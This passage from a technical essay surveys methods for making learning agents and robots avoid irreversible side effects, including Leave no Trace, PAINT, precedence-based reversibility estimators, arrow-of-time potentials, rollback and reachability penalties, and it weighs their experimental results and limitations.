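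Arbital's entry raises a similar problem from physics. Even the twitch of a thumb has a minute gravitational effect on distant atoms, and small movements of air can alter the weather a year later. If an agent incurs a penalty for every variable it affects, all its actions incur the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which one it chooses. This failure might not show up in testing, because an agent with a crude model of the world would detect few effects and behave carefully. Once it had a better model, in which everything affects everything else, it would behave as if it had no penalty.

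Fisher and Krutilla accept that many things are irreversible, but reply that some losses are much harder to make up for than others. They put the mass extinction of species among the losses that people can neither reverse nor easily compensate for. Farmers can use fertiliser in place of the organisms that fix nitrogen in the soil, but other things that ecosystems do have no substitute. This reply preserves the distinction between a lost afternoon and a lost species, but deciding whether one thing is an adequate substitute for another requires knowing what people wanted from the original.

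Sunstein's own answer is that people who worry about irreversibility have two separate concerns, which are option value and the loss of things that are unique, meaning that people don't value them on the same scale as money or as each other. On this view, calling the extinction of tigers a huge financial loss would misrepresent what people object to. He adds that environmentalists usually mean changes that are large and harmful as well as permanent. Those qualifications make the idea usable in law, where judges and officials can argue about what is serious or unique. But a machine would need information about what people value to apply them, and the third premise was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

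A designer can avoid the simplest form of the objection by leaving time out of the state description, so that a robot that puts a chair back counts as having restored the room even though a minute has passed. Few people would disagree with that choice, but it still involves deciding which differences matter.

### Precautions that cannot be undone

The other main objection is that caution may itself require irreversible steps. Economists call an investment irreversible if its cost is *sunk*, meaning that the investor can't recover it, as with spending on an advertising campaign. Sunstein applies this to climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the judge Richard Posner argued that modest emissions cuts now would buy an option to slow warming more cheaply later. But factories can't recover what they spend on equipment to cut emissions, and some economists have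 used the same theory to argue for investing less until more is known. Cutting fossil fuel use may also increase the use of nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. Sunstein concludes that decision-makers often face irreversible losses whether they act or wait.

The two-period model gives clear advice because only one of its alternatives is permanent. Fisher and Hanemann's version allows for permanent losses on either side. They take the value of later information if the authority controls pollution now and subtract its value if the authority does nothing. The difference strengthens the case for control if it is positive and weakens it if it is negative. For the robot, information about the object is worth 7 if the object still exists and nothing if the robot has already destroyed it, so the difference favours waiting. If something else would perish during the wait, the value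 of information about that second thing would count against waiting. The robot could then no longer rely on reversibility alone, because either course would permanently remove an option and it would need to know which option mattered more.

One reply is that losses on both sides are not always equal. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy organisation that defends precaution, grants that offshore oil wells and the nuclear plants that could replace them both carry risks. But saving energy could also make many of the wells unnecessary, and the Center considers this to have no appreciable risk. Despite his objection, Sunstein thinks the irreversible losses from climate change are probably large enough to justify the irreversible cost of cutting emissions further.

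This reply works well for many of the cases that first motivated the rule. A robot that walks around a vase permanently loses the time taken by two extra steps, but almost anyone would agree that this loss is smaller than a broken vase. The agent needs only a rough idea of what matters to get such a case right, though it would need a much better one if the delay held up an ambulance.

### A minimal form of value alignment

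These objections leave room for the more modest claim that reversibility and similar measures require less knowledge of values than a full account of what people want. Krakovna's phrase "minimalistic value alignment", from her interview on AXRP, describes this aim. Her example is a well-known thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips. She treats the destruction of everything else as a side effect of the goal, and thinks many other imagined catastrophes are side effects too.

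Krakovna doubts that a useful measure of impact can be wholly independent of values, so she also considers whether it would be simpler to have the agent learn values directly. She isn't certain that a measure which includes human preferences would be any easier to build, but she thinks it might be easier to interpret. If the agent's reward has a separate part for keeping impact low, people can examine that part on its own, even if the agent learned it from human preferences.

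## Training an agent to undo its own work

An agent can practise undoing an action to find out whether it can undo it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) built a training method on this idea. A robot that learns by trial and error has to attempt its task many times, and somebody usually has to put everything back after each attempt while the robot waits and learns nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the robot to learn safety rules, such as not hitting itself except when clapping, by learning to clean up after itself.

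### Two policies that take turns

The robot learns two policies. The *forward policy* does the task and earns the task reward. The *reset policy* tries to bring the environment back to its starting condition and earns a separate reward for doing so. Both use the same set of actions, and each can learn from experience gathered under the other. Training repeats these steps:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
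2. The robot looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action, which estimates how well a reset would go if the robot took it.
3. If the Q-value reaches a threshold, Q_min, the robot takes the action and the forward policy proposes another.
4. If the Q-value is below the threshold, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. This is an *early abort*. The reset policy also takes over when the time for the attempt runs out.
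5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, a person restores the environment. This is a *hard reset*.

Unlike a penalty, an early abort is a veto, meaning that it blocks an action however much task reward the action would earn.

In the simplest case, the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, so its Q-value estimates the probability that a reset will succeed. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot does not take an action if the estimated chance of resetting afterwards is below 40 per cent.

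This probability differs from the degree of reversibility because it concerns a return to the starting condition and depends on the reset policy's current ability. As the reset policy improves, the veto blocks fewer actions and the robot can explore further.

N failed reset attempts don't prove that the robot is stuck, because a better reset policy might have worked. A larger N avoids some hard resets, but a stuck robot wastes more time before anyone helps it.

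### When the estimates disagree

A robot's Q-values can be badly wrong for states it hasn't seen before. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several networks to estimate the same Q-value, each from a different random starting point. They compared three rules for combining the estimates. The robot aborts under the optimistic rule only if every estimate is below the threshold, under the realist rule if the average is, and under the pessimistic rule if any estimate is.

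Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and three networks estimate the chance of a successful reset at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The robot proceeds under the optimistic rule because the highest estimate is above 0.4. It also proceeds under the realist rule because the average is about 0.43. It aborts under the pessimistic rule because the lowest estimate is below 0.4.

A robot that follows the pessimistic rule may never learn its task, even though that rule sounds safest. Eysenbach and colleagues tried all three rules in a gridworld, a small simulated grid of squares. With high thresholds, the realist and pessimistic agents failed to solve the task, and only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. In simulated robot tasks, the choice of rule had little effect on the number of hard resets or final performance.

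### What the experiments found

The gridworld contained trap squares that the agent could enter but not leave. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent, with little effect on how long the agent took to solve the task. A second grid had two goals, one of them in a trap. Both goals gave the forward policy the same reward, but early aborts kept the agent out of the trap.

Eysenbach and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots. In the pusher task, an arm had to push a puck to a goal and could knock it out of reach. The arm learned more slowly than one that got a hard reset after every attempt, but eventually did as well with half as many hard resets. In the cliff cheetah task, a running robot could fall off a cliff. It needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with the standard method and ended up with a higher reward, possibly because it spent less time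 stuck at the bottom.

Learning to undo can help even when nothing is irreversible. In another task, a robot had to swing a ball into a cup. With only a forward policy and no resets, it kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it, because that earned the full reward. It therefore never learned to swing the ball in reliably from below. With a reset policy, it kept taking the ball out and got more practice.

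In the pusher task, allowing four reset attempts instead of one reduced hard resets by a factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by somewhat less than a quarter. These results come from simulations, where a hard reset takes no effort. Eysenbach and colleagues left tests on real robots for later work.

### What the reset reward leaves out

Eysenbach and colleagues specified what a successful reset looked like, though they did not tell the robot which actions were dangerous. For the cheetah, the reset reward depended on how far the robot was from its starting point, whether it was standing, and how much effort it used. For the pusher, it depended mainly on how far the puck was from its original position. A reset counted as successful if this reward was above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

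The robot has no reason to avoid damage that the reset reward doesn't measure. Suppose the pusher's arm knocked over a vase beside the table and then put the puck back. The reset would count as a complete success, so the Q-value would give no warning the next time. The designer could add the vase to the reset reward, but would then have to foresee what the robot might break, as with a list of prohibitions. A reward for restoring everything would make the list unnecessary, but the starting state may not be the right thing to compare with.

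The problem is harder in the real world because a physical robot has to judge from its sensors how far it is from the starting state, whereas a simulator can give the exact distance. Eysenbach and colleagues propose that the robot has left no trace if nobody can distinguish the state before the task from the state after the reset. The robot can apply this test only to what its sensors detect, so if its camera can't see a crack in a cup, it will treat the cup as restored.

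Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. First, the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. It might have to break one vase to learn to protect the next, and the first might be irreplaceable. Second, the method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of hard reset its own penalty. Someone would have to set those penalties, and the robot would then be using information about what people value.

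The method also assumes that the robot can return from at least one of the states where the task reward is highest, so it doesn't suit an irreversible task such as making an omelette.

### Asking people where the point of no return was

A robot using Leave no Trace asks for help only after its resets have failed. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognise when they are stuck. Their method, PAINT ("proactive agent interventions"), relies on people to label states as recoverable or unrecoverable. A state is recoverable if the agent can get from it back to a starting state.

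A person can find the point of no return with a binary search, because labelling every state would take far too long. Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 steps and ended up stuck. The person looks at step 500. If the agent could still have recovered then, the point of no return came later, so the person looks at step 750. If the agent was already stuck there, the person checks a step between 500 and 750. Each answer halves the range, so about 10 labels are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The person can then label all the states before the point of no return as recoverable and the rest as unrecoverable.

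This shortcut assumes that an unrecoverable state stays unrecoverable until someone resets the environment. This is true by definition when the agent acts alone, because an agent that can recover at step 600 could also have recovered at step 500 by doing what it did next. The assumption fails when something other than the agent makes recovery possible. Suppose a robot gets stuck at step 300 and a passer-by frees it at step 450. The person labelling the run looks at step 500, sees nothing wrong and marks all the earlier steps as recoverable, so the agent learns that getting stuck was safe.

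PAINT uses the labels to train a classifier that estimates whether a state is recoverable, and the agent asks for a hard reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. PAINT also uses the labels to penalize unrecoverable states, replacing the task reward there with a number lower than any reward the task can give. If the lowest task reward is 0, the replacement might be −1. An agent that stays stuck then receives −1 at every step, which adds up to −100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

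This penalty, as Xie and colleagues call it, works more like a veto because the agent loses the task reward altogether. They prove that if each action always has the same outcome in a given state and the labels are correct, any action that leads to a recoverable state has a higher Q-value than any action that doesn't. But every state from which the agent can't recover receives the same low reward, so an agent that has already lost one mug would not be penalized further for dropping a second before help arrived.

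Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation. A robot that had to move a mug to one of four places on a table needed 80 hard resets, and one that had to insert a peg needed 124, or about one for every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods, including Leave no Trace and an estimator that needs no labels, required up to 15 times as many. PAINT used about 1,000 labels for the mug task and 2,100 for the peg task. In a maze, about 3,300 labels covered 200,000 states.

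The maze also showed that an inaccurate classifier can still help an agent. The classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as recoverable but marked everywhere else as unrecoverable, including places the agent could have left. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it gave the agent less to explore. However, the same classifier could hinder the agent if the goal were later moved, since it had partly learned where the agent needed to go instead of where it could get stuck. They also warn that if an agent first meets an unrecoverable state late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise it, which delays the call for help.

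With PAINT, people answer questions about recoverability rather than about what they value, but someone still has to decide what the agent must recover. In the mug task, the designers drew a boundary on the table and treated a mug dropped outside it as unrecoverable, so a mug chipped inside the boundary would have counted as recoverable.

### Robots that practise for hours

By late 2026, robot arms could practise simple tabletop tasks for hours with only occasional help. People still chose the tasks and had to reset objects that the robots dropped or knocked over. Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network is trained on recordings of robots, so the robots start with some skill.

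*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes four ways to prepare a robot's next attempt. The robot can plan a reset based on what it sees, run reset code written in advance, or use a separate learned reset policy for each task, as in *Leave no Trace*. It can also skip the reset and find another task it can do with the objects where they are.

In *Tether*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a robot for 26 hours without resets between tasks. They designed household tasks so that each ended in a state where another could start. For example, after putting a toy pineapple on the table, the robot could move it to a shelf or into a bowl. The robot produced more than 1,000 successful demonstrations, and people stepped in five times, for about a minute in total.

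In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm practised eight tasks that formed four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. An AI model picked tasks the robot could attempt in the current scene, favouring those the robot often failed. Average success rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent over five runs. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, in 7 it couldn't separate the objects, and in 2 an object was out of reach.

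Fang and colleagues argue that a robot able to reset any scene would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn. This is a good reason to skip resets during practice, but skipping them gives up the part of Leave no Trace that limits side effects. A robot that can carry on from any usable scene doesn't need to put things back. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, objects drifted from their original places, and this variety was useful for training, but a robot that worked this way in someone's kitchen would leave it rearranged.

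### Why learned resets still fail

Other research returned to learned resets and found them hard to train. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language-action models on 16 simulated tasks that involved putting objects on plates and other surfaces. When the simulator reset the scene after every task, both models reached 65 per cent success. When it reset the scene only every 32 tasks, one reached 2 per cent and the other 0. Objects scattered as the robot worked, and some ended up out of reach.

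Returning the arm to a fixed position between tasks, which needs no human help, raised the better model's success rate to 14 per cent. A learned reset in the style of Leave no Trace did not improve on this. Wu and colleagues explain that putting an object back was as hard to learn as the original task, and the robot could get stuck while learning it. A short program that requested a reset whenever an object had fallen or moved out of reach raised the success rate to 64 per cent. It also did better than the learned reset when both had the same total number of resets.

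Their training loop has no step that blocks an action before the robot takes it, so the result is stronger evidence against learned resets than against early aborts. The successful program also took the objects' positions directly from the simulator, an advantage a real robot would lack.

Tasks with several steps are a further problem for learned resets. If a robot has to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close the drawer, it can fail at any step and leave a different mess each time. A single reset policy would need practice with every kind of mess. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rollout to Reset*, instead trained a robot in small skills, such as closing the drawer or returning the lemon to its plate, and had a language model combine them into a plan. The robot restored the scene in 76 per cent of 100 trials, compared with 52 per cent when each task had its own reset policy.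 On three new tasks, with no further training, the figures were 74.7 and 1.3 per cent.

The system checks the scene after each skill and calls a person if something has gone wrong. It reduced the time people had to spend by 72 per cent compared with resetting everything by hand. *RADAR* (2026) also uses an AI model to plan resets, reversing the last step first. If the reset fails, RADAR keeps the recording of the successful task and leaves the scene unrestored. This is reasonable for collecting data, but a safety rule would have to treat the failed reset as the more important result.

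### What people still decide

People can do much of their work before training starts. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI programs wrote the code that reset the scene and judged success, with feedback from people. Robots at eight stations then practised unattended and reached up to 99 per cent success at tasks such as inserting pins, with up to eight tries at each. Fixed limits kept each robot within a safe range of movement and limited its grip force, so a bad contact made the grippers stall instead of breaking something. These protections didn't require the robot to estimate what it could undo.

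One of the tasks was to cut a zip tie. A cut tie can't be rejoined, so resetting this task can only mean preparing for the next cut. The reset code can work perfectly even if every attempt uses up a tie.

Someone also has to decide how long a robot should keep trying before it asks for help. Eysenbach and colleagues said that the number of attempts should depend on how burdensome a hard reset is. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured this burden with a homemade arm that moved a cube into a tray and back again. One rule let the robot keep trying while the cube was within reach, and the other also made it call a person after two failures in a row. The second rule raised interventions per success from 0.14 to 0.29 and saved no robot time.

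This seems to be because failing twice didn't mean the robot was stuck. After failing to put the cube in the tray, the robot succeeded on its next attempt 62 per cent of the time, about the same as its overall rate of 60 per cent. People spent most of the extra time under the second rule on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, which could have happened under either rule. The comparison is tentative because the experiment covered only 51 minutes of robot time, but it suggests that a robot should look for the cube instead of counting its failures.

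Finally, people have to say what counts as restored. Jiang and colleagues describe the target as a list of relations, such as "the lemon is on the plate" and "the plate is on the table". Exact positions can vary, which makes the reset easier and would suit most households. But these relations don't cover damage, so a bruised lemon on a chipped plate would also count as restored.

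## Estimating reversibility from experience

A learned reset needs a target, and PAINT needs people to say when an agent got stuck. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither. It uses only records of what an agent observed as it acted, and estimates reversibility from the order of events. If two events always occur in the same order, the step from one to the other is probably irreversible.

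Ferret illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball that each fall from a table. The glass starts at table height (A) and ends in pieces on the floor (B), and A comes before B in every repetition. The ball falls from table height (A) to the floor (B) and bounces back to roughly A, so the sequence is A, B, A. This sequence contains two pairs of an A and a B, one in each order. In a randomly chosen pair, A comes first with probability 1 for the glass and 0.5 for the ball.

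### Learning which event comes first

This probability is called *precedence*. For an agent that follows a policy π, Grinsztajn and colleagues define it as

ψ_π(s, s′) = P(s′ comes after s, given that both occur in the same run)

where the two moments are random picks from the run. To score an action a in state s, they look at how often s comes *after* the state s′ that the action leads to:

φ̄_π(s, a) = the average of ψ_π(s′, s) over the states s′ that might follow a

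They call this score the *empirical reversibility* of the action. It is 0 for dropping the glass and 0.5 for dropping the ball.

In a large environment an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so nobody can simply count the pairs. Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network to estimate precedence instead:

1. The program takes two observations from one run, no more than a fixed number of steps apart.
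2. It shuffles them and keeps a record of their true order.
3. The network converts each observation into a list of numbers, combines the two lists and outputs a probability for the order.
4. The program compares this output with the true order and adjusts the network.

The training needs no rewards or human labels, because the time stamps show the correct order of events. The first step limits how far apart in time two events can be, because distant events tend to be either trivial or impossible to put in order.

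### What a low score proves

The score depends on what the agent happened to do, whereas the degree of reversibility assumes the best possible way back. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove two bounds that connect them. One concerns the policy that produced the data:

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2

Here φ_π(s, a) is the probability that the agent returns to s if it takes a and then follows π. The factor of a half arises because a return doesn't erase the original order. Suppose the ball bounces back in half the runs and rolls away in the rest, so that φ_π is 0.5. Each run where it bounces back scores 0.5 and each of the others scores 0, which gives an average of 0.25, exactly half of φ_π. If an action scores 0.1, the agent therefore returns to s at most 20 per cent of the time.

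The bound works in only one direction, so a high score doesn't prove that an action is safe. A robot might start every run at the foot of a ramp, seldom manage to climb it, and usually stay at the top when it does. In the few runs that include both places, the robot is mostly at the foot first. Rolling down therefore gets a high score for reversibility, although the robot probably wouldn't get back up.

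The other bound covers all policies. Suppose the agent takes every action with a probability of at least ρ in every state, and some sequence of K moves is certain to undo the action. Then

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ ρᴷ / 2

because an agent that acts partly at random will sometimes stumble on the way back. If it has four actions and picks one at random 10 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.1 / 4, or 0.025. For a return of two moves, the bound is 0.025² / 2, or about 0.0003. A score below that proves that no such return exists.

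For a 17-move return, like the one from the Sokoban push, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. No network could measure a score that small. The agent would have to make the push more than 10²⁷ times, on average, to find the way back once by chance.

The thresholds in the experiments were 0.2 and 0.4, far above either figure. At those levels, the theorem doesn't rule out that a competent agent could undo a rejected action every time. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that their estimates for Sokoban were highly accurate in experiments, even though undoing a push can take many moves. The bound does not explain this accuracy. The network may be applying what it learned from easy positions to harder ones.

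### A penalty and a veto

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimates in two ways. The first, *Reversibility-Aware Exploration* (RAE), compares the observations before and after each step and subtracts a penalty from the reward if the step looks too hard to undo. The agent may still take such a step if the task reward is large enough.

*Reversibility-Aware Control* (RAC) rejects any action the agent proposes whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold, then draws another until one passes. This requires a second network, because the program has to judge the action before it has a next observation to compare. The second network learns from the first to score an action using only the current observation.

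Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the penalty on Cartpole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent normally earns 1 point per step, up to 200. When they removed this reward and left only the penalty for steps that looked irreversible, the agent still reached 200. The result depends on the task, because a leaning pole is hard to bring back and letting it fall also counts as failure. The researchers warn that penalizing an agent too often could teach it to end the episode as soon as possible, which here could mean dropping the pole.

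For the veto, they raised the limit to 50,000 steps and trained the estimator on a random agent's runs, which lasted 20 steps on average. Ferret reports that with the veto in place and a threshold of 0.4, a random agent balanced the pole for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and M-DQN, balanced it for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The random agent had learned nothing about balancing, but there are only two actions, so vetoing one forces the agent to take the other. When the pole leaned left, the estimator rated moving left as more reversible, and moving left also steadies the pole.

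Ferret says that the veto can guarantee safe behaviour "from the very first step in the environment". However, the estimator had already learned from many runs in which the pole fell. Dropping a pole in a simulation does no harm, but a robot that learned to carry glasses this way would first need training runs in which glasses broke.

The hardest test was Sokoban, where pushing a box into the wrong place can make the level impossible to finish. An agent that explores at random soon gets stuck and wastes the rest of its run. Only about 1 per cent of actions are irreversible, so the estimator has few examples of them to learn from. Grinsztajn and colleagues added the penalty to IMPALA, an established learning algorithm, and tested it on 1,000 levels. The agent got stuck less often and scored higher than IMPALA alone, and it eventually solved nearly all the levels.

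Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible action, for example because a box has to end up against a wall. The agent must have accepted the penalty in those levels, which a perfectly accurate veto would have made impossible to complete.

### Brown grass in Turf

Grinsztajn and colleagues designed another environment, Turf, to test for side effects. An agent has to cross a field to reach a goal. A stone path leads there, but it isn't the most direct route, and any grass the agent steps on turns brown. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

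An agent trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, ignored the stone path and walked across the grass. With the penalty, it learned to keep to the path. For the veto, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained the estimator beforehand on random runs and set the threshold at 0.2. The agent then took longer to learn to reach the goal than it did without the veto, but it never spoiled any grass during training in any of 10 runs.

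This is close to what supporters of reversibility hope for, since the agent avoided damage that nobody had told it about. But the experiment can't distinguish between avoiding damage and avoiding any lasting mark, and the brown squares count as damage only because the reader assumes that grass should stay green. If a farmer wanted a track worn across the field, the brown squares would be an improvement, but the recorded runs and the estimator's scores would be the same, and the agent would still keep off the grass.

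The result also depends on what the picture of the field leaves out. If each step left a visible scuff on the stones, walking on the path would look as irreversible as walking on the grass, and the veto would leave the agent no way to reach the goal. Real grass might recover in a week, but an estimator that compares observations only a few steps apart would not detect the recovery. Turf also provides a harmless route every time, so the agent never has to weigh the grass against the goal.

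### A potential that rises with time

An earlier method gives each state a number instead of comparing states in pairs. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a network to produce a number h(s), which they call a potential, that rises on average as time passes. Training maximises the average of

h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)

while a second term keeps h from growing without limit. If an agent moves back and forth between two states equally often, the rises and falls cancel out, and both states get the same potential. If it only ever moves one way, the potential rises. The agent then receives a reduced reward,

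r̂ₜ = rₜ − c × max(h(sₜ) − h(sₜ₋₁), 0)

where c sets the size of the penalty.

One test used a 7-by-7 grid in which about half the squares held a vase, and the agent broke a vase by stepping onto its square. After training on 4,096 random runs, the potential stayed level while the agent walked around, but the potential jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke, so it effectively counted broken vases. Precedence can't count them, because a room with one broken vase and a room with a hundred both almost certainly come after the intact room.

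Rahaman and colleagues then trained an agent to reach a goal in this grid. It earned 1 point for each step closer and lost 4 for each broken vase. It broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty, but it also reached the goal less often. Unlike Turf, this grid sometimes had no route to the goal that avoided breaking a vase, which may explain some of the failures.

The potential can't show which direction of change is better. In another grid, tomato plants dried out a little at every step unless the agent watered them. The potential rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one, roughly in proportion to the moisture the plant gained. Rahaman and colleagues showed that a fall in the potential could therefore serve as a reward for watering, which suits a gardener who wants tomatoes. A gardener who wanted the plants to die back to clear the bed would get the same potential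 but need the opposite reward.

Equal potentials also don't prove that an agent can travel between two states. Rahaman and colleagues point out that two states may have the same potential because no route connects them.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Both methods can mistake an agent's habit for irreversibility. If a robot always cleans the kitchen before the hall, the estimator will classify the step from kitchen to hall as irreversible, even though the robot could turn round at any time. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They rely on the agent's behaviour changing as it learns, and they use training methods that encourage some randomness. These measures reduce the risk, but an agent that has mastered its task may well settle into a routine.

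An estimator can also be misled by records of a skilled agent. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery. In records of a restorer at work, each pot is broken first and whole later. An estimator trained on these records would rate breaking a pot as reversible and mending it as irreversible, so a veto on irreversible actions would allow the breakage and block the repair. These ratings are reasonable for the restorer, who can mend what she breaks and has no reason to break what she has mended, but they would be badly wrong for a robot that can't mend anything.

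Rahaman and colleagues therefore collected their data with an agent that acts at random, which is too clumsy to repair a pot. But such an agent may never reach important parts of a complex environment. Grinsztajn and colleagues criticise the earlier method for this, and their own estimator can learn alongside the agent as it improves. They still used random runs for the long Cartpole and for the veto in Turf, which were enough because those environments are small. An estimator that learns alongside the agent can draw on more of the environment, but, as with Leave no Trace, it learns about a danger only after the agent has encountered it.

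Anything that changes steadily with time can also mislead an estimator. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock signal to the vase grid, the potential rose with the clock, although most of the jumps for broken vases were still visible. A precedence classifier could do worse, because if its observations include a clock or the gauge of a draining battery, it can put any two of them in order from that reading alone, and every action will seem irreversible.

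The threshold is a further problem because a setting that suits one task may not suit another. In the long Cartpole, lower thresholds gave much shorter runs than 0.4, while in Turf 0.2 worked well. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that a high threshold could prevent an agent from learning its task, and one that is too low could let some irreversible actions through. They add that the right setting depends on what is at stake. A robot that gets stuck may only end an experiment early, while tasks that involve human safety might call for no tolerance at all. Someone choosing a threshold therefore has to judge how bad the consequences would be, and that judgement can't come from the order of events.

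An outside test suggests that a few human answers can help more than a large amount of unlabelled experience. Xie and colleagues compared PAINT with a version of RAE to which they added a rule for requesting help. In one task, where a simulated running robot could flip onto its back, PAINT reached its final performance after about 750 resets, using roughly 8,700 labels. RAE learned significantly more slowly for the same number of resets. They chose the thresholds for RAE and compared observations at most 10 steps apart, so RAE might have done better with a different setup.

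### Cancelling a step after taking it

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, raise several of the same objections to precedence, including overfitting to the agent's habits and the use of a single threshold. They add that neither RAE nor RAC can help an agent once it has taken a bad step. Their method combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state.

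The estimate comes from counting returns. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the program starts a record with a deadline K steps later. If the agent is back in s before the deadline, the record gets y = 1, and otherwise y = 0. The program then updates its estimate Φ:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Φ(s, a) + αy

With a small α, this approaches the probability that the agent returns within K steps under its current policy. The method subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the agent's reward, so the penalty is larger for actions that the agent seldom comes back from. The count needs no classifier, but it works only if the program can recognise exactly the same state again. That is easy in the two test environments, which have 48 and 500 states, and much harder with camera images.

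The program uses Q-values to decide when to undo a step. After a step, it adds the reward to the discounted Q-value of the best next action. If the total is at or below three times the current Q-value of the action just taken, the program puts the agent back where it was. In CliffWalking, one of the two environments, the reward is −1 for an ordinary step and −100 for a fall from the cliff. All Q-values start at −1, so the limit is initially −3. The total after an ordinary step is −1 + 0.99 × (−1), or about −2, so the agent carries on. After a fall, the total is about −101, so the program undoes the step.

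In the other environment, Taxi, the agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. Picking up or dropping off in the wrong place is illegal and costs 10 points. Sorstkins and colleagues tested each part of the method separately, over 100,000 episodes per agent. The full method in the table also makes larger corrections to Q-values after bad steps.

| Agent | CliffWalking: average return | Falls per episode | Taxi: average return | Illegal moves per episode |
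|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.2 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.4 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

Rollback produced all the improvement. The reversibility penalty alone did worse than ordinary Q-learning, and adding it to rollback slightly lowered the return. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to the many steps in these environments that leave the agent where it was or send it back to the start.

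The environments are poor tests of reversibility because their worst outcomes are easy to undo. A fall in CliffWalking returns the agent to the starting square, where it can try again. An illegal drop-off in Taxi changes nothing. Both are bad only because the designer gave them a large negative reward, which also triggers the rollback. The agent with rollback alone did not estimate reversibility, so its success shows how useful an undo command is to an agent that has already been told what counts as a mistake.

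The agent doesn't seem to have learned to avoid those mistakes, either. In Taxi, the full method cancelled about 111 moves per episode, almost the same as the number of illegal moves the ordinary learner made. This suggests that the agent kept attempting illegal moves and the program kept cancelling them.

The method also needs someone to guess in advance how easily actions in the environment can be reversed. In CliffWalking, it worked best when Φ started at 0 or 0.1, which treats almost every action as irreversible until the agent learns otherwise. In Taxi, the best starting value was 0.8 or 0.9.

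Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback requires a way to restore the previous state, such as a saved checkpoint. A simulator can do this by resetting a few numbers, but they note that it can be difficult in real systems. A robot has no command that restores a glass it has dropped. If it did, dropping the glass would be reversible, and the robot would not need to estimate reversibility.

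## When the task itself requires an irreversible step

Even a robot that could undo any action would have to leave some eggs broken to serve an omelette, so a veto on irreversible actions would stop it from breaking the first egg, however large the reward. The designer could exempt eggs, but a robot that also cuts wood and posts letters would need more exemptions, and avoiding irreversible actions was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

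### Replacing the veto with a penalty

Krakovna and colleagues let the agent take irreversible steps at a price. At each step it receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the new state is from a baseline s′, such as the starting state, and β is the penalty for each unit of d.

If d is 1 for breaking either a vase or an egg and the agent is penalized only once, any β between 0.02 and 1 keeps it from breaking the vase in the earlier example but still lets it make the omelette.

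The penalty must also discourage unnecessary damage during a task that requires some damage. This depends on how d is defined.

### One broken egg and a burning kitchen

The simplest definition of d is *unreachability*, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the present state:

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

The value of d is 0 if the agent can return with certainty and reachability is not discounted, and 1 if it can never return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 17-move return gives a d of about 0.16, so the agent also gets a small penalty for changes that take time to undo.

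A cooking robot that has broken one egg can never return to the starting state, so d is already at its maximum of 1. If the robot then sets the kitchen on fire, d is still 1. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues use this example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) to show that such a measure gives the agent no reason to avoid unnecessary damage once the task has required some damage. The penalty may even encourage haste, because if the robot receives the same penalty at every step until the omelette is done, it can reduce the total only by finishing sooner.

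Comparing each state with the one just before the action solves only part of the problem. The fire would then add another 1 to the penalty, but a single action that broke a hundred vases would still add no more than an action that broke one.

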